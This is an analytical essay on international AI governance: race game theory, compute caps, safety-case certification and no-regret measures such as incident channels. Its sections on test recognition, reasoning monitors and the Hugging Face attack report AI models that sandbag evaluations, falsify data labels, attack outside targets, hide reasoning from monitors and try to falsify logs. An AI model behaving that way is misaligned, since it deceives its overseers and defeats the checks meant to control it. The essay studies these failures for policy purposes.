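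They also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence anyway. The United States is 90 percent confident that it can control its superintelligence, and it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Building therefore carries a 10 percent risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20 percent risk, so the United States builds.

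To change that decision, an agreement only has to convince the United States that the chance of a Chinese project is below 10 percent. A government that saw a 1 percent risk of losing control of its own AI would need to be more than 99 percent sure that China was not building, while one that saw a 50 percent risk could hold back even if it thought there was a 49 percent chance that China was building. Inspectors therefore have to be far more reliable if governments are confident about alignment.

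The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Drawing on this argument, Katzke and Futerman expect the same problem to defeat any treaty on AI in general, since military and civilian AI look alike and armies will use both. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, at least until better algorithms or training spread over many sites made hiding it easier.

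The weaker assumption is that states care only about survival. A state that wants to avoid defeat is satisfied if nobody builds superintelligence, but a state that wants dominance gives up its chance at it by holding back. If victory is valuable enough, the stag hunt can turn back into a prisoner's dilemma, so it matters whether a government fears its rival or hopes to dominate it.

### Four situations

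Some races have no shared solution because the two states are unequal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled this in a preprint that nobody has yet peer-reviewed. Two of its seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban. Each state either races or pauses, and four variables determine which it prefers:

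- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how much chance affects who wins.

In their model, Roussel and colleagues set safety at 1 for a state that pauses and at 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They base this risk on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Median forecasts of extinction are nearer 5 percent, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys are very uncertain.

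The four situations are:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |
| Trust | Both would rather pause together than race, but each fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, even if they expect it to end badly |

The appendix derives four thresholds, two for each state, but the pairs have the same form. Write s for the safety level of a racing state, Q for the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ, the gain in speed from racing. A state will join a pause if

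C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × Q − 1,

and will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × Q − 1.

In a winner-takes-all contest with σ at 0.1, two evenly matched states race if both governments think losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in the Trust situation, where diplomacy can determine whether they pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, with W at 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the gains from AI would make a pause easier to agree on.

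The thresholds change if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the leader should pause regardless of what its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state will join only once C exceeds 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses alone and gives its rival a chance to overtake. Two governments with identical fears may therefore choose differently, and the one behind is harder to persuade.

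Roussel and colleagues keep the risk from racing at 15 percent. Varying it in their formulas for the evenly matched states shows what alignment difficulty does:

| Risk from racing | C needed to join a pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 73 |

As alignment gets harder, a joint pause becomes easier to keep, but a state that pauses alone loses more. That loss, shown in the last column, rises because the model assumes that a state that accepts more danger also gains more speed. Nobody knows whether AI development works that way. If cutting corners saves little time, a state would lose much less by pausing alone than the table suggests.

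Like Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this one cannot represent very hard alignment, because a pause in the model makes superintelligence completely safe when it arrives. Another RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that accounting for risks that build up as AI advances could also create conditions for cooperation.

### What leaders believe

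States act on the risk their leaders perceive, whatever the real risk is. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the creation of national AI safety institutes. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when an earlier American administration was in office. They also concede that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth it.

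American leaders' public statements are mostly consistent with a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to do so. Rendall and colleagues observe that his administration has announced that it intends to achieve "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. The government has also allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if it believes the country is in a race for survival.

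China's position is less clear. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that Americans constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, though this is a company's plan and not the government's. The forum post mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken of "loss of control" over AI, but its author is unsure what to make of this. The speech shows only that Xi finds the subject worth mentioning, not that he believes the risk is 50 percent.

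Whether leaders hold back depends as much on how bad they think defeat would be as on the risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton said of the atomic bomb that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials who share the slogan's view might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the payoff table, such officials would value the rival's order at 0 or less, so they would rush even at Carlsmith's moderate risks.

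Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asks what would stop four such rich, powerful and unusually persuasive people if they decided together to pause. She also asks whether Xi Jinping is really beyond reason or incentives, and whether the four have nothing he wants.

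Grace's questions are useful because people often appeal to game theory without naming the obstacle. But they apply only if the four already want a mutual pause. In November Amodei called a pause both undesirable and infeasible, so he at least would rather race carefully than stop. Governments would also have to agree, and her argument works only for leaders who are already afraid.

Carlsmith recognises a worse case than either game, in which one leader does not believe in the danger and so would rush whatever anyone else did. Suppose your government holds the moderate beliefs in the payoff table and your rival holds the easy ones. The rival prefers to rush, so you do better by rushing too, with a payoff of 0.29 instead of 0.08. Both countries then race, although you believe the race has a 55 percent chance of ending in extinction and the rival puts the chance at 2.5 percent.

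More inspections would not help, because the rival does not want to hide what it is doing. By its own estimates, it gets 0.98 if it rushes while you hold back and 0.594 if both hold back. To change its choice, a reward for restraint or a penalty for rushing would have to be worth more than 0.386, over a third of the value of winning outright. For a state that is behind, access to chips or a credible threat of sabotage might be enough. Few inducements would stop a leader that expects to win safely.

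The alternative is to change the rival's mind, but making it doubt that alignment is easy may not be enough. A government that thinks alignment is either easy or moderately hard must be more than 90 percent confident that it is moderately hard before holding back becomes the better choice when its rival also holds back. If it thinks alignment is either easy or very hard, 44 percent confidence that it is very hard is enough. The small chance of the worst case therefore strongly affects whether a government will cooperate.

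The decision can be close, as with the government in the earlier example whose beliefs changed with the evidence of 2026. With its original beliefs and the payoffs above, it would rush even if its rival held back. After the attack on Hugging Face, it would hold back, by 0.55 to 0.52. After the good results from automated alignment research, it would narrowly prefer to rush again, by 0.57 to 0.56. If its rival gave slightly more weight to the good results or slightly less to the attack, the two governments could see the same events and reach opposite decisions.

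## Capping capabilities or certifying alignment

Governments that draw opposite conclusions from the same events can still sign one agreement if its rules depend on something they can all measure, either how powerful a system is or how safe it is. A cap forbids every system above some limit of power, while certification allows any system, however powerful, if its developer can show that it is safe.

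A cap can limit compute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does. It can also limit what a model is able to do in tests, such as breaking into networks or working unaided for long periods. Or it can limit a combination of properties, as Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre would have people build "tool AI" instead of systems that are at once general, autonomous and highly capable. Carlsmith expects people to lose more by this than Aguirre hopes. Carlsmith sees tool AI as a temporary stage, because a permanent limit would need permanent enforcement and would give up the benefits that tool AI can't provide.

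### One training run under each rule

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose agent with 2 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take 200,000 chips of the H100 class about four months. (The run and the limits below are invented.)

If states cap training at 10²⁷ operations, the run is illegal. Inspectors don't have to examine the model. They need to know only how many chips the company is using and for how long, and they have about two months before the run crosses the limit. The cap would also prohibit an equally large run to train a weather-forecasting model. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, the company could lawfully train an equally capable agent eight months later. To keep that agent out of reach for five years, states would have to lower the cap to about 10²⁵ operations.

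If states instead forbid any model that can do a month of AI research unaided, the company may start training. Testers examine the model at intervals and stop the run when it reaches the limit. Better algorithms do not make this limit obsolete, and the weather model passes. However, a forbidden model already exists by the time anyone detects it. The testers also have to get the model to show its full ability. As Rodriguez points out, researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests after working out that a high score would prevent their deployment. So a cap on tested ability does not entirely avoid the alignment problem.

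Under Aguirre's rule, the company could use its chips for a narrow scientific model, or perhaps for a general assistant that only answers questions. Inspectors would have to keep watching, because customers can turn an assistant into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it run. Aguirre discusses hardware that might help, including chips that reveal their location, connect only to approved machines, or limit how fast they run a model.

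Under certification, the company submits a safety case before it starts training. The case might claim that the agent could not escape from the training site, would not try to, and would be noticed if it did. Since the agent does not exist yet, much of the evidence has to come from smaller models. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at smaller scale to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". If the evaluators accept the case, the company can train its agent without a limit on operations. If they reject it, the run cannot go ahead, even if it is small.

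### How the choice depends on difficulty

Enforcing a compute cap doesn't require a theory of alignment, and the cap works the same way whether alignment is easy or impossible. If alignment is easy, the cap deprives the world of safe and useful systems, but the world loses little if alignment is very hard, because the blocked systems would have been dangerous.

Certification depends on whether evaluators can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. The table below uses the risks under racing from the earlier worked example as the share of proposed systems that are unsafe. It assumes that evaluators approve 95 percent of safe systems and that unsafe systems become harder to detect as alignment gets harder. All figures are illustrative.

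| Alignment | Proposed systems that are unsafe | Unsafe systems that evaluators catch | Approved systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 30% | 70% | 12% |
| Very hard | 95% | 5% | 95% |

In the easy case, certification cuts the danger tenfold and delays almost no one. In the very hard case, it achieves nothing, because unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones, and it would do harm if it led governments to relax. In the moderate case, certification more than halves the danger, but one approved system in eight is still unsafe. To get that share below 1 percent, evaluators would have to catch about 98 percent of the unsafe systems.

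These figures also assume that each developer gets one attempt. If an unsafe system has a 30 percent chance of passing an examination, the chance that it passes at least once in five independent attempts is 83 percent. Developers do try again. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had become less honest about its own actions, OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base, according to reporting quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Retraining is sensible if it corrects the fault, but the test results become misleading if it only teaches the model to pass. Evaluators would need tests that developers have never seen and a limit on resubmissions.

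Alignment might also be easy to achieve but hard to demonstrate. Evaluators who insisted on strong evidence would then reject safe systems, and certification would in effect become a halt that nobody had agreed to.

### The state of safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a frontier model and noted that a full version could run to hundreds of pages. It thought that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and that a case should ideally set an upper bound on the probability that training or deploying the system causes a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system does not pose unacceptable risk, but concludes that such cases need more work before they can inform decisions. In *Clear, Compelling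 Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still thought the foundations needed rethinking.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published its first guidelines for making frontier training safer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should track how often models recognise tests, stop training if the rate passes a set threshold, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use of the model by staff or customers.

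By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and public release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI says the requirements slow its releases. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, and that tighter security has significantly delayed research.

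Certification exists at the end of 2026, but the company seeking it also does the reviewing. At OpenAI, staff do the reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee their decisions. Zvi thinks OpenAI's plan would be a great improvement if the company carried it out fully, though he is not sure it would be enough. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That would let rivals check one another, but all of them would still want to release models.

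### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators learn about a model mostly by watching how it behaves, so they need it to behave in tests as it would in use. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, often noted in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent.

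Astra behaved well in most of Apollo's tests. In one, which required it to label data for a simulated study of AI welfare, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time.

Suppose evaluators run 30,000 tests and see no failures. They can then say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If an agent performs a million tasks a day, that still allows up to 100 failures a day. If the model recognised half of the tests as tests and the evaluators discard those, the bound rises to 1 in 5,000, or 200 failures a day. They can discard only the tests in which the model wrote down its suspicion. A model that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing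 it could pass any number of tests.

Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets or took similar malicious steps in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the result overstates the danger. However, models from other developers have wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated, and then attacked them.

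OpenAI's best answer to models recognising tests is to build the tests from real work. It took 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce that step with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. Remarks about being tested appeared in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests but more often than in Sol's runs (2.8 percent) or the original work (0.76 percent). On tasks where neither model had made such a remark, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

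This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary coding. But an evaluator deciding whether to allow a much more capable system needs to know what that system would do with an opportunity that never came up in past work.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Evaluators who cannot trust a model's behaviour can read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Investigators learned much of what they know about the attack on Hugging Face this way. To measure how well this method works, OpenAI has a second model, the monitor, read a model's reasoning and answer a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint changed the model's answer. OpenAI then checks whether the monitor was right.

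OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that monitors did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's at most lengths. This was mostly because Astra wrote less and left out evidence that monitors need. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length, though not in every case. In one test using health questions, a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave an explanation that appeared unrelated to the opinion. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but actions alone don't always show whether a failure was deliberate.

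OpenAI also tests whether a model can control its written reasoning on request, such as by avoiding certain words while solving a problem. Evaluators want this ability to be low, because a model that has it could hide its intentions. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. OpenAI is still investigating why the rates differ. It has found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so a task that requires written reasoning should still leave traces. However, the range of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning has grown a great deal.

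These results come partly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI released Astra because its other alignment results were better than Sol's. But OpenAI wrote that if monitoring keeps declining like this in future models, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It pledged to accept no further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations.

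An agreement could turn that pledge into a rule by forbidding models if monitors cannot read their reasoning reliably enough. A developer could keep increasing capability as long as people could still follow the model's reasoning. States would also have to keep this monitoring reliable. OpenAI's September guidelines advise against showing a model's reasoning to the automated graders used in training, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good might learn to hide the rest. Inspectors could confirm that a developer follows this advice only by examining how it trains its models, which developers want to keep secret.

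### Approval between rivals

An international body has to see a developer's methods to judge its safety case, and some of the body's staff may pass them on. Carlsmith raises this problem for approval between rival states. A cap largely avoids it, because an inspector who counts chips learns little about how a company uses them.

A leaked safety case could help a hidden project catch up with the leader sooner. Suppose the project has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the leader's secret methods are four times as efficient as the project's own. To catch up, the project needs a 40-fold gain in efficiency, which takes about 43 months if efficiency doubles every eight months. If the leak gives it the leader's methods, it needs only a tenfold gain, which takes about 27 months. The leak would shorten the time the agreement could safely last by 16 months.

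States would find certification harder to share if alignment is difficult, which is also when they would need it more. If good behaviour in tests were enough to certify a model, evaluators could question it remotely and learn little about how it works. But if they have to look for hidden goals, they need access to the model's internals and probably its training records.

Carlsmith considers several ways around the problem. One is to share methods freely, which would change less than it seems if spies will steal them anyway, though he expects national security officials to resist. Another is a halt with no approvals, which would be simpler, but he thinks governments are less likely to adopt an agreement that leaves no room for harmless uses. He also considers more neutral evaluators and AI-assisted checking, but does not work out how they would operate.

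One version of AI-assisted checking would place an AI examiner in a sealed facility with the developer's methods and let it report only "approved" or "refused", so almost nothing could leak. But each state would have to trust that the examiner was aligned and that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty, so the states would first have to certify the examiner. They might manage this if the examiner were much weaker than the systems it examined, but it might then miss what those systems were hiding.

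Sharing safety research is easier. It can also reveal secrets, but developers could withhold some of it as long as each one's safety case satisfied the body that approves the next step.

### Pausing when tests find danger

A cap and certification can work together. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten review earlier proposals and recommend a conditional AI safety treaty. States would set a compute threshold, and developers could exceed it only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

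Compute here only determines which training runs get examined. The company with the 2 × 10²⁷ run would cross the threshold and face audits, but could finish training if the auditors found nothing alarming. The weather model would probably pass quickly. Because crossing the threshold doesn't by itself stop a run, states could set it well below the level they consider dangerous, so algorithms could improve more before the threshold became outdated.

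Making a pause conditional on audit findings also makes the treaty easier to sign for governments that disagree about how hard alignment is. A government that thinks alignment is easy expects the audits to find nothing, so it gives up little by signing. One that thinks alignment is hard expects the audits to lead to a pause, so it can sign too. They would have to agree in advance on which audit findings are unacceptable, because once a model exists, the country that is behind will want a pause and the leader will not.

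The main weakness is that the pause depends on tests that models now recognise. At level 8 of Martin's scale, a misaligned system passes them all, so it never triggers the pause. Even if the tests work, they may detect the danger too late, as Rodriguez warns of any rule triggered by dangerous capabilities.

It also matters how a rule treats inconclusive test results, such as Apollo's results for Astra, which were neither alarming nor reassuring. If development stops only when auditors find unacceptable risk, a model with such results goes ahead, but if development continues only when the developer has shown safety, the model waits. As long as most results are inconclusive, the choice between these rules decides almost every case.

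| Belief about alignment | Design that suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, and easy to show | Certification with behavioural tests | Developers may train models to pass |
| Probably easy, with some doubt | Conditional treaty, with a pause if auditors find danger | Inconclusive results allow development to continue |
| Moderately hard | A cap that rises one step at a time, each step needing an approved safety case | Evaluators learn the leader's methods |
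| Very hard | A low compute cap with no exceptions until researchers have a theory that covers stronger systems | Better algorithms make the cap go stale |

The third design, which combines a cap with safety cases, is close to what Carlsmith favours, with standards that apply again at each new level of capability. If the evaluators make a mistake, the cap prevents a jump to a much more dangerous system. The safety cases give states a reason to raise the cap, which a cap alone would not.

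A government might think alignment is either easy or very hard, with little in between. It would expect today's models to pass their tests in both cases, so neither certification nor a conditional treaty would help it learn which is true. A cap set a little above the strongest existing systems would serve it better. If alignment turns out to be easy, the cap delays some benefits, but people can keep using the models they have. The cap is also the only one of these rules that would have stopped developers from building more capable models if alignment is very hard.

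## Measures worth adopting at every level of difficulty

Caps and certification suit particular beliefs about alignment, but governments could start with measures that help whichever belief is right. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, made a case of this kind in December 2026, saying that Britain and China need not agree on everything to agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and testing (Wickham, *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*).

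People often call such measures "no-regret" policies. To qualify, a measure must appeal both to someone certain that alignment is easy and to someone certain that it is very hard, even if their reasons differ, after they count its cost and the ways it could backfire. The table below applies this test to six candidates. The entries are judgements, and several depend on how a government carries out the measure.

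| Measure | Benefit if alignment is easy | Benefit if moderate | Benefit if very hard | Cost | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel between states | Rivals are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | Developers also learn of failures they may share | A serious report might persuade leaders to halt | Low | States could lie through it, or treat it as enough |
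| Protecting weights from theft | Keeps obedient models from criminals and hostile states | Preserves a lead that could pay for a slowdown | Gives anyone who breaks a halt less to start from | High, because it slows research | Hides projects, and makes sabotage harder than bombing |
| Outside evaluators in laboratories | Could expose abuse by a company's own leaders | Catch failures that staff overlook or excuse | Small for testing, larger for checking that a halt holds | Moderate | False comfort and leaked methods |
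| Biological and cyber safeguards | Reduce the main remaining danger | Buy time for safety research | Close some routes that an uncontrolled AI might use | Moderate | Shared tests and software flaws could teach attackers |
| Verification research | Small, mostly for arms control | Lets rivals slow down together | Makes a halt possible to enforce | Low for research, high once installed | Builds monitoring that could outlast its purpose |
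| Preparing to slow down | Insurance | Allows a quick response to bad evidence | A start, though the warning may never come | Low until used | Abuse of emergency powers, or an excuse to carry on |

### Reporting incidents between states

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents" and China's State Council on "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for all AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

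The main reason for an AI incident channel does not depend on alignment being hard. An AI agent that breaks into another country's systems may look the same to the victim whether somebody sent it or it acted without orders. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that amid the present mistrust between major powers, governments could easily take such an incident for intentional escalation. Australia has already reported a breach of a government health data portal by an OpenAI agent, according to Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

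A phone call alone would not reassure the victim much. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital and Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. If Washington would blame a runaway agent in either case, the call should not change Beijing's estimate. But suppose Washington also hands over the agent's logs and helps shut it down. If an innocent government would always do this and an attacker would do it only one time in ten, Beijing's estimate should fall to about 6 percent.

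The channel therefore has to carry evidence, which companies will be reluctant to share. Logs are also less reliable than they look, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs to hide their activity. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information.

Triolo also said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He expects them to do so when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as the loss of a hospital. An attack like July's would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. Any threshold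 will work only if companies recognise incidents. In June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, but they failed to recognise the incident.

The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks, but did not mention the dialogue. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement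 in any written statement from the talks.

Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or a definition of an incident by early December. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

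American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that it did not survive the change of US administration. The delegations were also badly matched, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. A permanent technical staff on each side would help with both problems, and Triolo suggests housing it in existing AI safety institutes.

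The most likely harm is that leaders will treat the channel as a substitute for stronger rules. For now, though, there may be no stronger rules for it to displace. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights skips the cost of training it and can remove its safeguards. If alignment is easy, the thief will be able to control the stolen model. If it is moderately hard, a developer that meant to use a seven-month lead for safety work could lose most of that lead in a day. If it is very hard, a country that broke a halt could use theft to start from the strongest existing model.

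Companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft, yet they remain exposed. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, neither company is close to level 5, the level needed to defend against the most capable states. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that experts want more investment and government oversight.

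OpenAI has said that tighter security significantly delayed its research, so a company that protects its model weights properly while its rivals don't will fall behind. That is a reason to make security a common standard, at least within a country. Companies could still publish their models' weights under such a standard, so supporters of open models need not oppose it unless it also restricts publication.

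Security that prevents theft can also do harm. A rival that can no longer see into a project may assume the worst, and one that can no longer sabotage it quietly may consider a missile strike. Strict limits on what each employee can see also leave fewer people in the company able to notice an executive training a model to be secretly loyal to him. The remedy is to give a few trusted outsiders access to the project.

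### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Unlike testers who get a finished model for a few days, these embedded evaluators could follow a training run from the start, read internal reports and ask why staff had dismissed an alert.

The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the findings and see that problems are fixed. The companies will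 meet regularly to agree on standards, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could pick a lenient auditor and still comply.

More than two months later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was still calling for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. This suggests such access is far from common, although it does not show what access Anthropic itself has allowed.

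Government testers have made some of the most useful discoveries. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 and simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra, but it tests models by agreement with their developers. In the United States, a June executive order set up voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports federal testing, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

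Outside evaluators add more when their methods differ from the company's. Suppose a company's staff miss 30 percent of serious failures. If outside evaluators also miss 30 percent and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 percent get past both. If the evaluators rerun the company's tests, they may miss almost the same 30 percent. Common standards make evaluations easier to compare, but they could also lead every evaluator to miss the same failures.

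If alignment is very hard, everyone may fail to detect a misaligned system, and an evaluator's approval could then make governments more confident in it. Pessimists about alignment can still want outsiders inside the companies, because outsiders can see whether a company is training a forbidden model. This is much easier than judging whether a permitted model is safe.

### Biological and cyber safeguards

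Better screening of orders for viral sequences and more secure software would guard against misuse, which is a reason for rules even if alignment is easy. Someone who expects alignment to be hard would see less benefit in these measures, but still some, because an uncontrolled AI might also need to order viral sequences or break into computers. The measures would hinder early systems, though probably not a superintelligence, which might find methods that nobody had thought to block.

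Daily Sabah reports that in early December 2026, leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged the immediate adoption of advanced encryption because they were concerned about AI's growing ability to solve complex mathematical problems. The NSA said that unspecified discoveries by these companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other US officials added in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Any country can replace its encryption without a treaty, and the new encryption protects it equally from spies, criminals and runaway AI agents.

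Cooperation is harder when a defence requires states to reveal a weakness. A description of a software flaw helps attackers who read it before the flaw is fixed, and a detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen itself contains dangerous information. Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategic initiatives at OpenAI, urged American negotiators in November to consider what information they could expect in return for what they shared. States could lower this risk by exchanging results and general methods while keeping the most sensitive test questions to themselves, but they would then have to take some of each other's results on trust.

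### Verification research and chip tracking

Every plan for joint restraint needs a way to check compliance, so advocates of a slowdown and of a halt both want governments to fund research on verification. People who think alignment is easy have less reason to support this research, beyond its possible use in arms control. But the research costs little, and engineers can test methods at one or two volunteer data centres without monitoring anyone else.

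Tracking chips in use is a much bigger step. It helps every plan for restraint, but opponents of binding limits fear this kind of monitoring. A full register of large chip clusters would also give a hostile government a list of targets.

Supporters of a race also have a reason to track chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities rent remotely in overseas data centres. To enforce such a rule, officials have to know where chips are and who is using them. Inspectors under a joint agreement would need the same information, so the United States could build much of the monitoring system a treaty would require without having signed one.

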